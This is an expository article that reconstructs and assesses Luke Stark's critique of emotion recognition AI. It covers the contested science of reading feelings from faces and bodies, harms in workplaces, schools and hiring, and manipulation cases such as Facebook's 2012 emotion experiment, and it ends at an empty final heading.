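# Luke Stark's critique of emotion recognition and affective computing

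## Stark's argument and the technology it is aimed at

Emotion recognition, also sold as emotion AI, is software that infers a person's emotional state from signals such as face, voice, heart rate or text. Companies have used it to rate job candidates in interviews, to warn call-centre staff about angry customers and to spot drivers who are about to fall asleep. The technology grew out of affective computing, the research field that builds machines to recognise, simulate or respond to human emotion.

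Luke Stark, a historian of computing at Western University in Canada, argues that emotion recognition software rests on contested science, and that it serves to monitor, sort and influence people whether or not it works. The second claim is harder for vendors to answer than a complaint about error rates, because they cannot address it by promising a better model.

### How an emotion recognition system works

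In an invented example, Maria handles claims by video call for an insurance company that has put emotion recognition software on its employees' webcams. In each frame, the software finds her face, marks points on it such as the corners of the mouth and the edges of the brows, and codes their movements as lowered brows, tightened eyelids and pressed lips. Many systems do this coding with a numbered list of facial muscle movements that the psychologists Paul Ekman and Wallace Friesen published in 1978. Others feed the pixels directly into a neural network.

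A second program then assigns the movements a label, such as "angry", "happy" or "sad". Engineers trained this model beforehand on thousands of labelled photographs of faces, adjusting its internal numbers until its output matched the labels as often as they could manage. For Maria's face at 10:42, the model computes a score for each label, scaled so that the scores add up to one: angry 0.80, neutral 0.11, sad 0.05, disgusted 0.04. The dashboard shows only the highest-scoring label, "angry, 0.8". Because this score is above the company's alert threshold of 0.7, Maria's manager receives a message and takes her off calls for the afternoon.

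At best, the 0.8 estimates how often faces like Maria's were labeled "angry" in the training photographs. It does not measure how angry she is or the probability that she feels anger. The people who labeled the photographs were usually looking at a picture of a stranger, or of someone posing on request, and did not know what that person felt. The system can also only score labels from a fixed list. Maria may be squinting at a claim number in small print, but if "concentrating" is not on the list, the system can only score her expression using other labels.

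In 2005, emotion recognition software rated the Mona Lisa's expression as 83% happy, 9% disgusted, 6% fearful and 2% angry, according to Northeastern Global News' *AI can read your face. But are your feelings an open book?* (2026). These scores add up to 100%, as they would for any face, including a painted one.

Companies sometimes answer that the emotion score is only one factor in a decision. Os Keyes, who researches technology ethics at the University of Washington, told Tech Monitor that even a small factor can change the outcome, because somebody has to choose a cut-off. If the cut-off is 65%, for example, an emotion score that lifts a person's total from 64% to 66% changes the decision.

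Emotion recognition systems can use more than faces. In *The Ethics of Emotion in AI Systems* (2019), Stark and Jesse Hoey, a computer scientist at the University of Waterloo, sorted the systems by the data they collect. Their list includes optical data such as gait and facial movement, the tone and cadence of the voice, bodily measures such as skin conductivity and blood flow, and written words and emoji. The Institute for the Future of Work's *When machines misread our feelings* (2025) adds changes in typing speed. All of these are proxy data, measurable signals that stand in for a feeling the system cannot observe. Researchers use the term digital phenotyping for inferring someone's mental or emotional condition from data their phone or watch has gathered.

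### Picard's programme and Ekman's theory

Rosalind Picard, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), coined the term "affective computing". Her 1995 technical report, *Affective Computing*, defined it as "computing that relates to, arises from, or influences emotions". As one helpful use, she imagined a computer piano teacher that tracks a pupil's timing and watches their face for interest, pleasure and distress. It would give harder exercises to a pupil who plays well and looks pleased, and would slow down and encourage one who looks frustrated and makes many errors. If a pupil plays every note correctly but looks distressed, the computer may have to ask why, since the cause could be a moving requiem or a stuck piano key.

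Picard's scenario drew on the work of the neurologist Antonio Damasio, whose patients with frontal-lobe damage had lost some of their ability to feel and, with it, much of their ability to decide. She reasoned that if people need emotion to think well, a machine that ignores emotion will be a poor assistant to them. She also wanted machines to notice when users were getting frustrated, and liked to tell the story of a New York chef who threw his computer into a deep-fat fryer. But she wrote in *Affective Computing for HCI* (Picard, 1999) that some machines are useful as rigid tools and can stay that way.

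Picard's statements about how much a machine could learn about a feeling are not entirely consistent. The 1995 report contains many cautions, including that heart rate rises with exercise as well as with emotion, and that the same situation does not move everyone equally. Yet Picard also wrote there of evidence that systems could begin to identify "both emotional expression, and its generating state". Many years later, she told Tech Monitor that inferring an interior state from outward signals was a step too far. Even with context and good signals, she said, "you can still be wrong", because what the machine has "is not the feeling" itself.

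The industry has been less careful. Picard co-founded Affectiva in 2009 and left in 2013. By her account, the company's software was meant for jobs such as testing advertisements, where researchers could compare viewers' faces with what the viewers reported. According to Tech Monitor, Affectiva's website later advertised the detection of "complex cognitive states".

To build a product, engineers also needed a theory of which labels to use and why a face should reveal them. Most adopted basic emotion theory, the view that a few universal emotions each have a recognisable bodily expression. Its best-known defender is Ekman, who studied under the psychologist Silvan Tomkins. Tomkins had argued that nine affects are innate. In the 1970s, after fieldwork with flash cards in Papua New Guinea, Ekman developed this idea into a claim about signals that anyone can identify. The usual list is anger,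 disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise. If the theory is right, a model trained on enough angry faces can recognise anger in a stranger from anywhere. Andrew McStay, professor of digital life at Bangor University, told Tech Monitor that this "works really well for technologists", who at the conferences he attends talk far more about computer vision than about psychology. Royer (2021), in *The Ethics of Emotion in AI Systems (Research Summary)*, reports Stark and Hoey's finding that most emotion AI on the market rests on basic emotion theory, though many psychologists, notably Lisa Feldman Barrett, dispute the theory.

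### From emoji to emotion AI

Stark took two history degrees at the University of Toronto and a doctorate in media studies at New York University, then worked as a postdoctoral researcher in Microsoft Research Montreal's group on fairness and ethics before joining Western University. In March 2021 Google offered him $60,000 for a project on how companies were rolling out emotion-detecting AI. He turned it down over the company's treatment of its AI ethics team, whose leaders, Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, had both just left. Gebru said Google had fired her, while Google said it had accepted her resignation. The company dismissed Mitchell soon afterwards. KTVZ's *Google wants to give researchers money*, a CNN report, quotes the letter in which Stark declined "in solidarity" with the two. A Google spokesperson said he was the first to decline in 15 years and more than 6,500 grants.

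Stark first studied emotions that people deliberately express through machines. In the early 2000s he noticed that MSN Messenger users had to think about tone, which voice and gesture would normally convey. He thought emoji were "a sort of silly thing to research", as he told Stone (2022) in *Artificial Intelligence and the Detection of Human Emotion*, but about ten years later he was writing about them with the scholar Kate Crawford. His doctoral project traced the origins of mood-tracking apps, in which users log their own feelings daily, according to NYU's *Luke Stark*. His later publications, listed in his 2024 curriculum vitae, *Luke Stark*, examine systems that do the judging themselves: the ethics of emotion AI with Hoey in 2021, software that ranks people by their bodies with the lawyer Jevan Hutson in 2022, and emotion AI in schools with Nathalie DiBerardino in 2023. Maria, at her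 webcam, has not chosen what to disclose in the way that someone picking a sad emoji has.

Stark has long been working on a book that is to join these strands. He called it *Orders of Emotion* while he was at Dartmouth College, then *Ordering Emotion* at Western University, and later *Reordering Emotion: Histories of Computing and Human Feeling from Cybernetics to Artificial Intelligence*. It had not appeared by late 2026, and his Western staff profile, *Charles Luke Stark*, lists it as "under contract" with the MIT Press. For now, readers have to piece together his case from articles and interviews.

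### The argument in four premises

Stark has never laid out his case as a numbered argument. The following arrangement is a reconstruction.

1. Emotion recognition systems measure proxies, not feelings.
2. The step from proxy to feeling is scientifically contested.
3. The inferences give the people who use the systems power over others, even when the inferences are wrong.
4. Procedural safeguards, meaning rules such as notice, consent and human review that govern how a system is used without forbidding it, do not cure this. Governments should therefore restrict or ban the use.

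Hardly anyone disputes that emotional expression is only a proxy for emotion. Stark and Hoey wrote in 2019 that data on emotional expression "imperfectly reflect human emotions themselves", and Picard says much the same. Her example is a listener's nod, which shows that the listener wants to look attentive, not whether he is happy. But this alone is a weak objection to emotion recognition, because a proxy can be reliable. Doctors trusted mercury thermometers to detect fevers because the height of the mercury rises and falls with the heat of the body. Much therefore depends on whether a lowered brow follows anger as closely as mercury follows heat.

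Stark makes two claims about that link, one empirical and one of principle. The empirical claim, as he told Stone, is that the data are unreliable, so nobody should use them in high-stakes decisions such as hiring or university admissions. The claim of principle is that machines can never know people fully through such data, "because our experience of emotion is always subjective". Better cameras would not weaken the claim of principle, but it proves less than it seems to. Friends also have incomplete knowledge of one another, and they can often tell when one of them is angry. An employer who wants to do somewhat better than chance will not be deterred by hearing that the knowledge is incomplete. Evidence that the software often misreads people, or misreads some groups more than others, could deter the employer, so the empirical claim is the one that needs defending.

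The claim about power does not depend on that evidence. Stark and Hoey wrote that models of emotion claim "a descriptive power that is also a prescriptive power". People, they argued, adjust themselves to fit a measure that passes for objective. Once Maria has lost an afternoon's calls, she will learn to keep her brows up. In 2020 a Canon subsidiary in Beijing fitted its office with doors that open in response to a smile, according to Northeastern Global News. An employee in a bad mood has to smile to get to her desk, so the door changes her behaviour without anyone learning how she feels. A more accurate system would not obviously be kinder. If Maria was angry at 10:42 and had decided to keep it to herself, a correct reading would take that decision away from her. This concern also connects Stark's work on emotion to his wider objection, with Hutson, to what they call physiognomic AI, software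 that infers or ranks people's character, abilities, status or future from their body or behaviour.

The argument could therefore still hold if researchers showed that faces reveal feelings quite well, because this would refute the second premise but not the third. It does need the third premise, however. If the software failed and gave nobody power over anyone else, its buyers would have wasted their money, and ordinary false advertising law would probably be enough to address the problem.

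Stark's case against keeping the systems and adding rules rests partly on consent, a point he made about facial recognition, a neighbouring technology that identifies people. He told Lowey (2025), in *Exploring the impacts of AI on people's lives*, that hurried passengers at an airport gate will almost never refuse a face scan, and he thinks it unfair to put them in that position. He also warned against relying on rules about how data are used, because an official who decides to break them has less to work with if nobody collected the data. Applying these points to emotion recognition is an inference, but it seems a fair one for Maria, who can hardly refuse her employer's webcam. Human review does not help her much either, since the reviewer is the manager who took her off the phones.

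Stark's conclusion is less settled than his premises. In his comments to Stone, he advised against high-stakes uses, which is narrower than opposing the technology outright. In their 2019 paper, Stark and Hoey based their recommendations partly on software agents that assist people with dementia and are meant to be "emotionally aligned" with them, and they described a method of modelling emotion that Hoey had helped to develop. Picard's piano teacher also reads a face to slow down a lesson. A ban wide enough to cover Maria's webcam would need some way to distinguish it from these uses. The European Union's AI Act distinguishes uses mainly by place, forbidding emotion inference at work and in schools with exceptions for medical and safety purposes.

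## Can feelings be inferred from faces, voices and bodies?

Psychologists and philosophers disagree about what an emotion is, so engineers have to choose a definition before they can test an emotion recognition system. In *The Ethics of Emotion in Artificial Intelligence Systems*, Stark and Hoey (2021) set out the main theories of emotion and the kinds of proxy data that engineers collect, and looked at what follows from each combination. They also warned readers not to take computer scientists "at their word" that their models can yield "ground truth about human emotions". In machine learning, ground truth means the correct answers against which engineers check a model's output.

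### Three theories and one heartbeat

According to Royer's summary of the paper, theories of emotion fall into three groups. Experiential theorists hold that an emotion is a feeling, a conscious experience linked to bodily sensations. Evaluative theorists think an emotion is closer to a judgement, and so is about something, such as a rude customer or a missed deadline. Motivational theorists think it is an inner cause that drives a person towards a goal. Basic emotion theory is a motivational theory, because Ekman built it on Tomkins's innate affects. Many theorists combine elements from more than one group.

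Suppose a watch worn by Maria, the claims handler, shows her pulse climbing from 70 to 95 beats a minute during a call. An experiential theorist would say that her pounding heart may be part of what she is feeling, but would have to ask her what the feeling is. For an evaluative theorist, the number means little without knowing what Maria made of the call. With the same pulse of 95, she may be afraid because the caller threatened to complain about her, or thrilled because he offered her a better job. A motivational theorist would want to know what her body is getting ready to do. Andrea Scarantino, in *Motivational Theories in Philosophy and Affective Science*, gives the example of a boss who is angry at an employee and is more likely to fire him than to buy him expensive concert tickets, but a pulse of 95 is consistent with many actions.

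Basic emotion theory offers engineers a simpler way to infer emotions. If each emotion has its own bodily pattern, a program can treat the pulse as one part of that pattern and match the pattern to an emotion.

What an observer can infer from a face also depends on the theory of emotion. Scherer, Ellgring and colleagues (2019), in *Dynamic Facial Expression of Emotion and Observer Inference*, worked from an evaluative theory in which particular facial movements come from particular judgements about a situation. They examined the idea that observers first work out those judgements and only then name an emotion. On this view, Maria's lowered brows might show that something is in her way, but a colleague would need to know more before calling it anger. By contrast, a program that counts Facebook's reaction icons can describe what users chose to display without inferring what they felt.

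Some computing researchers had made similar complaints years earlier. In *How emotion is made and measured* (2007), Boehner, DePaula and colleagues criticised affective computing for treating affect as just another kind of information, made up of discrete units or states inside an individual.

None of this shows that emotion is unmeasurable. In the 18th century, instrument makers built good thermometers while physicists were still arguing over whether heat was a fluid or a kind of motion. But the instrument makers could calibrate their thermometers against fixed points, because ice melts and water boils at the same marks every time under the same conditions. Emotion researchers' closest equivalent is a person's own report, which can be mistaken or dishonest.

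### Guessing at causes from clues

Stark's argument in *Artificial intelligence and the conjectural sciences* (2023) does not depend on which theory of emotion is right. He borrowed a contrast between two ways of knowing from the historian Carlo Ginzburg. Galileo could drop weights repeatedly, measure each fall and test a general law. The 19th-century art historian Giovanni Morelli identified who had painted a picture from the shape of the earlobes and fingernails in it. He was reasoning backwards from a trace to a cause that he could neither observe nor repeat. Philosophers call this abduction, and Ginzburg called the fields that depend on it, including history and psychoanalysis, conjectural sciences.

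Stark thinks conjecture has some value, since historians rely on it. But he argued that it needs someone who can judge the individual case, such as Ginzburg's card player, who reads an opponent's mood with a flexibility that no treatise on faces can teach. His main example of misused conjecture was a study in which Yilun Wang and Michal Kosinski tried to detect sexual orientation from photographs. They reasoned that people sometimes judge character correctly from a face, so a model with enough data should do so more often. Stark answered that such hunches lose whatever value they had once someone turns them into general rules. He also warned of the ecological fallacy, which is assuming that what is true of most cases must be true of the one at hand. He concluded that inferences about emotional state are "inappropriate for automation".

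This argument rules out too much if it is applied to every inference of this kind. Software that examines a medical scan also infers a hidden cause from a shadow, and Stark concedes that conjecture is present throughout diagnosis. Hospitals can test the software because a biopsy may later show whether it was right. The ecological fallacy occurs when Maria's manager treats "angry, 0.8" as a fact about Maria, not when the program gives a probability. The argument is stronger when limited to two points, that no test like a biopsy exists for anger and that the links between faces and feelings may differ between groups or decades. Only experiments can show how loose those links are.

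### How often angry people scowl

The best-known review of the experiments is *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, which Lisa Feldman Barrett published in 2019 with four colleagues, including the computer vision researcher Aleix Martinez. They reviewed more than 1,000 studies, concentrating on the six emotions on Ekman's usual list. They asked whether people reliably make the expected face when they have an emotion, whether they make it only then, and whether the answers hold across cultures. The evidence for all three was mostly insufficient. On average, people scowled in only about a third of the cases in which they were angry, though this is more often than chance would produce. People also scowl when they are concentrating or when someone tells a bad joke.

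Scowls that have nothing to do with anger can outnumber the angry ones. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that Maria is angry in 100 of 2,000 moments in her working week. If she scowls in 35 of the angry moments and in a tenth of the other 1,900, her webcam will record 35 angry scowls and 190 others. A scowl then means anger about 16% of the time (35 out of 225). Even if she scowled every time she was angry, it would mean anger only 34% of the time (100 out of 290). At 16%, a scowl still gives her employer some information, because the chance that she is angry is three times the usual 5%. A vendor could therefore truthfully claim to beat chance while most of its alerts were wrong.

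Many of the older studies asked untrained people to pose facial expressions, which invites stereotypes. Le Mau and colleagues (2021), in *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states*, used photographs of professional actors responding to detailed scenarios. One group of participants rated how far each scenario evoked 13 categories of emotion, and the researchers compared those ratings with the actors' facial movements. Only fear, happiness and surprise were associated with even moderately reliable and specific facial movements, so anger, the label on Maria's dashboard, was not. A second group judged the photographs with and without the scenarios, and their judgements varied with the context. Actors need not feel the emotions they portray, so the study is only indirect evidence about felt emotion.

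Research has also challenged the claim that people everywhere recognise the same expressions. In *Emotion Perception in Hadza Hunter-Gatherers*, Gendron and colleagues (2020) reported two studies with the Hadza, a semi-nomadic people in northern Tanzania. They found "little evidence of universal emotion perception" and thought it more likely that people learn from their culture what facial expressions mean.

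The strongest evidence on the other side comes from *Sixteen facial expressions occur in similar contexts worldwide* (2021), for which the psychologists Alan Cowen and Dacher Keltner and their colleagues ran neural networks over six million videos from 144 countries. One network scored the faces for 16 expressions, while others identified the context, such as a wedding or a fireworks display. Each expression tended to appear in similar contexts across 12 world regions, which shared about 70% of the pattern. But nobody asked the people in the videos how they felt. The network had also learned its expression labels from English-speaking raters in India, so it may have applied one group's reading of faces to everyone else.

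In a later experiment, *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* (2024), Cowen, Keltner and other colleagues did ask people what they felt. They collected 45,231 recordings of people reacting to short videos, mostly in North America, Europe and Japan, along with the viewers' reports of their feelings. Facial expressions predicted at least 12 dimensions of the reported experience. To find out which movements were involved, the researchers used a second network to measure 36 actions, including putting a hand over the face.

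So faces do carry information about felt emotion, including emotions that aren't on Ekman's list. But this does not justify Maria's dashboard, because a network can predict feelings better than chance across thousands of recordings and still be wrong about her. The viewers had also agreed to take part in a study, and had no manager to hide their feelings from.

### What affective computing researchers reply

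Many people in the field accept that a face alone is weak evidence of what someone feels, and resent having to answer for companies that pretend otherwise. In February 2020 MIT Technology Review ran an article headlined *Emotion AI researchers say overblown claims give their work a bad name*. Picard defended the field in a similar way when she complained that inferring an interior state goes a step too far. Ong (2021), in *An Ethical Framework for Guiding the Development of Affectively-Aware Artificial Intelligence*, proposed that developers should have to prove that a system works, and that the organisations that deploy it should answer for how they handle the data and what they decide with it. Mohammad (2021), in *Ethics Sheet for Automatic Emotion Recognition and Sentiment Analysis*, urged other researchers to face the ethical questions, since the same tools could improve public health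 or help a government suppress dissidents.

Accepting this defence means accepting much of Stark's second premise for many products now on sale. It leaves open whether better products are coming, though Ong is confident that researchers will eventually produce AI that can read people's emotions. Prégent (2026) raises a separate issue, arguing that accuracy alone would not justify such a system.

The case for better products rests largely on combining signals. Straulino, Scarpazza and Sartori (2023), in *What is missing in the study of emotion expression?*, pointed out that the face never stops moving and that muscles throughout the body take part in an emotional display, so a still photograph of a face discards much of the evidence. Suppose Maria's pulse is up in 60% of her angry moments and 20% of the others. Of her 35 angry scowls, 21 will then come with a raised pulse, as will 38 of the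 other 190. A scowl with a raised pulse means anger about 36% of the time, compared with 16% for scowls overall. But these figures hold only if scowling and pulse vary independently within each group of moments, and a tricky claim could easily make her scowl and quicken her pulse together without angering her. Knowing the situation also helps less than one might hope, because people report a wide range of emotions even while reading a book.

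Multimodal AI models now analyse faces, voices and words together, but the usual tests measure how well their output matches human labels, not what people felt. In 2025 Zheng Lian and colleagues introduced one such model, AffectGPT, and tested it on several collections of labelled clips. One of these, MELD, consists of scenes from the sitcom *Friends*, labelled by people who watched them. A model that does well on MELD can predict what viewers think the characters are feeling, but its score doesn't measure what the actors felt.

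### Reading emotion from radio waves

Some researchers try to detect emotions directly from the body. In February 2021, Stark appeared on CBC's *The Current* alongside Yang Hao, a professor at Queen Mary University of London (FIMS News, *Luke Stark discusses the implications of AI that can detect emotions*, 2021). The programme presented health care as a possible use of such research, but also covered critics' warnings that emotion detection was already doing harm.

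Hao's team had just published its experiment in the journal PLOS ONE. The researchers bounced radio waves off 15 people and extracted their heartbeat and breathing from the reflections. The participants watched videos chosen to evoke anger, sadness, joy or pleasure, and a neural network classified their signals as one of the four emotions. It was right 71.67% of the time for people whose data was not used in training, compared with 25% for guessing.

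The result is striking for a sensor that does not touch the skin. But the labels came from the videos, so a participant who found the sad film boring would still have been labelled sad. The network learned to distinguish 15 people's bodily reactions to four kinds of video. Outside the laboratory, researchers do not choose what people react to, and the same heartbeat could come from an argument or from climbing stairs. On Stark's account of proxy data, a better antenna would record the heartbeat more accurately but leave its meaning just as uncertain. Hao's team could reduce that uncertainty by testing the network on many more people and comparing its results with what they say they feel in daily life.

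### BayesACT, an alternative from Stark's co-author

Stark and Hoey did not reject affective computing as a whole. Hoey helped develop one of the methods they discuss, Bayesian affect control theory (BayesACT), which starts from the social situation rather than the face.

Its sociological half, affect control theory, assumes that people in a culture share rough sentiments about roles and actions. Sociologists measure these by asking people to rate each one on three scales: good or bad, powerful or weak, lively or quiet. Suppose that "customer" scores 1.2, 0.5 and 0.3. If a customer insults Maria, the impression he makes might shift to −0.8, 1.0 and 1.3. The theory calls the gap deflection and computes it by adding up the squared differences:

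D = (1.2 + 0.8)² + (0.5 − 1.0)² + (0.3 − 1.3)² = 5.25

The full calculation also includes Maria and the act of insulting. According to the theory, people try to act in ways that keep deflection low, and their emotions reflect how an event has changed the standing of those involved. The model can therefore predict that an insulted employee will be upset before a camera records her reaction.

The Bayesian half deals with uncertainty about who people think they are. A man with dementia, for example, may see himself as a patient or as the company director he once was. A program that helps him wash his hands assigns a probability to each possibility, updates the probabilities as he responds, and uses them to choose between a brisk instruction and a deferential suggestion.

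BayesACT is still guesswork about feelings. It predicts which emotions a culture would find fitting, so it will be wrong about a man who is secretly relieved at a funeral. Royer also notes that it can guide users towards socially normal behaviour, which fits poorly with Stark and Hoey's complaint that emotion models prescribe what they are supposed to describe. However, its assumptions are easier to inspect than those of a network trained on photographs, because someone who thinks the score for "customer" is wrong can look it up and dispute it.

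### How machine learning makes its labels

Much of the argument so far has been about psychology. In *Labels and Emotions*, Campolo suggests that critics should pay as much attention to the computing, because machine learning changes the idea of emotion it takes from psychologists.

Stark begins with an experiment from 1969. Ekman and his colleagues chose pictures that seemed to show a single pure emotion from 3,000 posed photographs, and asked people in several countries to match each one to one of six labels. Matching a picture to a word from a fixed list is also the form of a machine-learning task. Ekman and Friesen's later system for coding facial muscles was more precise but very slow. In 1992 Ekman estimated that a minute of film took an hour to code, and that a coder needed about 100 hours of training. In a report that year, he and a group of computer scientists outlined a solution,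 which was to turn each picture of 30 by 30 pixels into 900 brightness values and train a neural network on them.

Campolo argues that automating the judgement also changed it. Marian Bartlett, who built early systems of this kind, used algorithms that learned features from the whole face, partly because they might detect cues that researchers had overlooked. Her doctoral supervisor, Terrence Sejnowski, wrote of extracting the "underlying causes" of an image. Researchers who think this way can take a model's success at predicting labels as evidence that the labels correspond to something real beneath the surface.

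Engineers can abandon Ekman's six emotion labels and still build emotion recognition systems, which is a problem for critics who rely on the weaknesses of basic emotion theory. Lian and colleagues trained AffectGPT on descriptions covering more than 2,000 emotion categories, which AI models produced with some human help. The problem applies less to Stark's article on conjecture, because he objects to inferring hidden causes from patterns, wherever the labels come from. Campolo wants critics to also challenge how designers and companies interpret the outputs, in light of their own values. They could do that without first settling the dispute over Ekman.

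## How emotion inference can harm people, accurate or not

Critics of emotion recognition describe four main harms: manipulation, surveillance, pressure to display the emotions a system expects, and unjust sorting. Stark's third premise is that the people who use these systems gain power over others even when the inferences are wrong. This is puzzling in the case of manipulation, because it is hard to see how anyone could use the software to exploit Maria's anger if it cannot tell whether she is angry.

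Emotion recognition software can hurt a worker who takes calls in front of a camera in several ways. If it misreads her squint at small print, she loses an afternoon's calls. If she believes the camera can read her, she holds her brows up all day, even if someone has unplugged it. If the software reads her correctly, it exposes anger she had chosen to hide. A more accurate model would misread her squint less often, but it would give her no reason to relax her brows, and it would expose her hidden anger more often.

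### Surveillance at work

In *Emotion AI at Work*, Roemmich, Schaub and Andalibi (2023) trace employers' attempts to find out what their workers feel from surveys and interviews in the 1920s to personality tests in the 1960s and lie detectors in the 1970s. In 1988 the US Congress banned most private employers from using lie detectors. But American employers are adopting emotion AI while no regulation specifically covers it, according to the University of Michigan School of Information's *Emotion AI will not fix workplace*. One product, CallFinder, analyses the emotions of both customers and agents during calls.

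Roemmich and her colleagues interviewed 15 American workers for about 90 minutes each. Only six knew they had been subject to emotion AI at work. The researchers asked the other nine to imagine that existing monitoring at their jobs, such as security cameras, could also detect their feelings. To avoid leading anyone, the interviewers did not say "AI" or "surveillance" unless the participant used the term first.

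Participants saw the technology as a deep violation of privacy. The researchers also found that it could enforce emotional labour, the sociologist Arlie Hochschild's term for managing one's feelings as part of a job. Workers may act cheerful both because their employer expects it and to keep their real mood private. Roemmich and colleagues propose a right to "emotional privacy" in response.

Fifteen interviews cannot show how common these reactions are, and nine of the participants were predicting how they would behave. But there is older evidence that people change what they reveal when they think a machine can read them. In 1971 the psychologists Edward Jones and Harold Sigall described the "bogus pipeline", a trick in which researchers connect people to a fake machine and tell them that it detects their true attitudes. People who believe this tend to admit to views they would otherwise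 hide.

Faking an expression also makes the data less reliable. If Maria keeps her brows raised all week, her webcam will record fewer scowls when she is angry, and a manager who trusts the dashboard will conclude that she is content.

### Attention in the classroom

The pressure to display emotion is clearer in schools, because some reward pupils for displaying it. McStay's essay in the Digital Futures Commission's *Education Data Futures* (2022) describes the Class Care System, a product of the Chinese company Hanwang Education. The human rights organisation ARTICLE 19 found that pupils pretended to be interested to win the system's rewards. A pupil who nods along can also fool a teacher, but the teacher can check by asking a question.

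In *(Anti)-Intentional Harms*, DiBerardino and Stark (2023) attributed the problem with emotion recognition in classrooms to the idea of emotion the software relies on. The title plays on the philosophical term "intentional state", which means a state that is about something. The historian Ruth Leys had criticised Tomkins and Ekman for treating emotions as bodily reactions that need not be about anything. DiBerardino has also discussed the problem in *Emotion AI in education*, an Education Technology Society podcast episode on tools said to detect pupils' attention, concentration and interest.

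Suppose a pupil, Leo, is angry because his teacher marked a correct answer wrong. His anger contains a complaint, which the teacher can check for fairness. An emotion recognition system's label, "angry, 0.7", leaves out the complaint and presents Leo as a pupil in a bad state. If the teacher only tries to calm him down, he learns that his anger is a fault to fix, and his mark stays wrong. This can happen even when the label is accurate. *Problematic Paradigms*, a student poster that Stark supervised, called such systems "disempowering to children".

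This objection is weaker if the teacher uses the alert as a reason to ask Leo what happened, but a teacher with 30 pupils and a dashboard may not have time to ask.

### Hiring and physiognomic AI

HireVue, an American company that sells software for recorded job interviews, used to score applicants partly on their facial movements. In 2019 the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, complained about the practice to the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency. In January 2021 HireVue announced that it had stopped analysing faces, saying that its language analysis had improved so much that visual data no longer added significant value. It continued to score what applicants said.

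Keyes's point that a small score can tip a decision applies to hiring too. Suppose two applicants earn 71 and 70 points for their answers, and the software adds a meaningless face score to each, drawn at random from −2 to 2. The applicant with the weaker answers will score higher about 28% of the time. If the face score also runs one point lower for people from a certain group, an applicant from that group will score lower than someone outside it with equally good answers about 72% of the time. Unlike random error, this consistent bias puts the same people at a disadvantage every time they apply.

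In *Physiognomic Artificial Intelligence*, Stark and Hutson (2022) object to more than such errors. Physiognomy is the old practice of judging people's character from their faces. Stark and Hutson define its AI version as the use of software to "infer or create hierarchies of" people's body composition, protected class status (such as race or sex), perceived character, capabilities or future social outcomes, based on their "physical or behavioral characteristics". HireVue's old face scores fit the definition well, because they ranked applicants' prospects by how their faces moved.

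Although emotion is not on that list, Stark and Hutson include emotion recognition among the technologies they criticise because it analyses the body and behaviour to make claims about what a person is like or will do. By itself, the score "angry, 0.8" describes one moment of Maria's morning. The inference becomes physiognomic when her manager concludes from a month of such scores that she has a bad temper and should not be promoted.

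In a 2019 essay, Stark compared facial recognition to plutonium because he thought it too dangerous for all but a few uses. Stark and Hutson later quoted that essay's argument that reducing people to "legible, manipulable signs" has long been a way of dividing them by race, an objection that would hold even if the technology were more accurate.

An obvious objection is that Stark and Hutson's definition is too broad. It covers a typing test, which ranks people's capabilities by their behaviour, and a bathroom scale that estimates body fat from a physical signal. Few people would want to abolish either. Their own examples are narrower, and include software that supposedly detects criminality, sexuality or psychopathy from a face, a walk or a tone of voice. They could exclude the typing test by limiting the category to cases where the outward sign has no well-established link to the trait.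 But whether a system counted as physiognomic would then depend on the evidence for that link, so they would have to reject systems case by case rather than categorically.

They also call these technologies "snake oil at best" and no better at prediction than random number generators. This goes too far for emotion recognition, because the experiments with scowls and recorded reactions found links stronger than chance. A weak but real signal may be more dangerous to applicants than a useless one, because an employer who tests it will see some benefit and keep using it.

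### How a crude system can manipulate people

The main example of manipulation in *Algorithmic psychometrics and the scalable subject* (Stark, 2018) is an experiment that Facebook ran in 2012 on almost 700,000 users without telling them. The researchers hid some posts with positive words from one group, some with negative words from another, and a random selection of posts from a control group. Users' own posts then shifted slightly towards the mood of the posts they had seen. Adam Kramer, the Facebook researcher who led the study, put the effect at about one fewer emotional word per thousand.

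The software only counted words, a method its developers admitted was "quite crude". It could easily have misread a sarcastic post, but over hundreds of thousands of people such mistakes partly cancel out. So a company can influence a crowd without being right about anyone in particular. If a shop shows a soothing advert to a million people whom its software has labelled "stressed", and 2.1% of them buy something instead of the usual 2%, the shop gains 1,000 sales, even if most of those people were calm. The shop can compare sales to find out that the advert works, without learning what anyone felt.

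Stark thinks inaccurate models can also change people by giving them a standard to meet. He calls the person represented by a platform's measurements the "scalable subject" and argues that users are pressured to resemble it. In 2016, for example, Facebook gave its users a small set of reaction icons, which made their responses easier to count. A user with mixed feelings about a friend's engagement had to pick one icon or say nothing. The icons make an emotional response simpler to express, but it is harder to show that they simplify the feeling itself.

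The Cambridge Analytica scandal broke in March 2018, shortly before the article appeared. The firm had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users and boasted that its psychological profiles had helped Donald Trump win the 2016 election. Stark wrote several newspaper essays that year, including one in the *New York Daily News* whose headline urged readers to treat private Facebook data like medical data. In July, he warned in *The Boston Globe* that Silicon Valley's plans to improve people's "digital well-being" would also let companies collect more data about them.

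Cambridge Analytica is a poor example of emotion inference, however, because its profiles described personality, which changes slowly. Researchers also disagreed over whether the profiles worked. Sutton (2018) named both possibilities in his title, *Shadowy puppet masters or snake oil salesmen?* Kosinski, whose research the firm had tried to get, told Andrews (2018) that psychological targeting is effective. In a 2017 study with Sandra Matz and others, he had found that women bought more from a beauty retailer when its adverts matched their level of extraversion. The Washington Post (2018) doubted that this would work in elections, since many Americans identify more strongly with a party than with a beauty regimen. Stark himself called the effect on the election "an open question" and thought that the campaign's work with Facebook's own staff had probably mattered more.

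In *Don't quit Facebook, but don't trust it either*, published in The Conversation, Stark and the sociologist Denise Anthony gave examples of manipulation that requires no psychological profile. They wrote that Uber showed passengers phantom cars to make them think a driver was near. Other companies chose default privacy settings that suited themselves and relied on users not to change them.

There is little direct evidence that reading someone's emotions makes a message more persuasive. In 2017 a leaked document suggested that Facebook's Australian office had offered to help advertisers reach teenagers according to their mood. Facebook denied having such a tool, and the document did not show that mood-based adverts sold more. Lowey quotes Stark's remark that studies have found AI-written text much more persuasive than the average person, but this may be because chatbots can draw on more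 facts or answer objections faster, rather than because they infer emotions. Researchers could isolate the effect of emotion inference by giving one chatbot live readings of the user's face and another live readings of a stranger's face, then comparing how much each changes people's minds.

### When the reading is right

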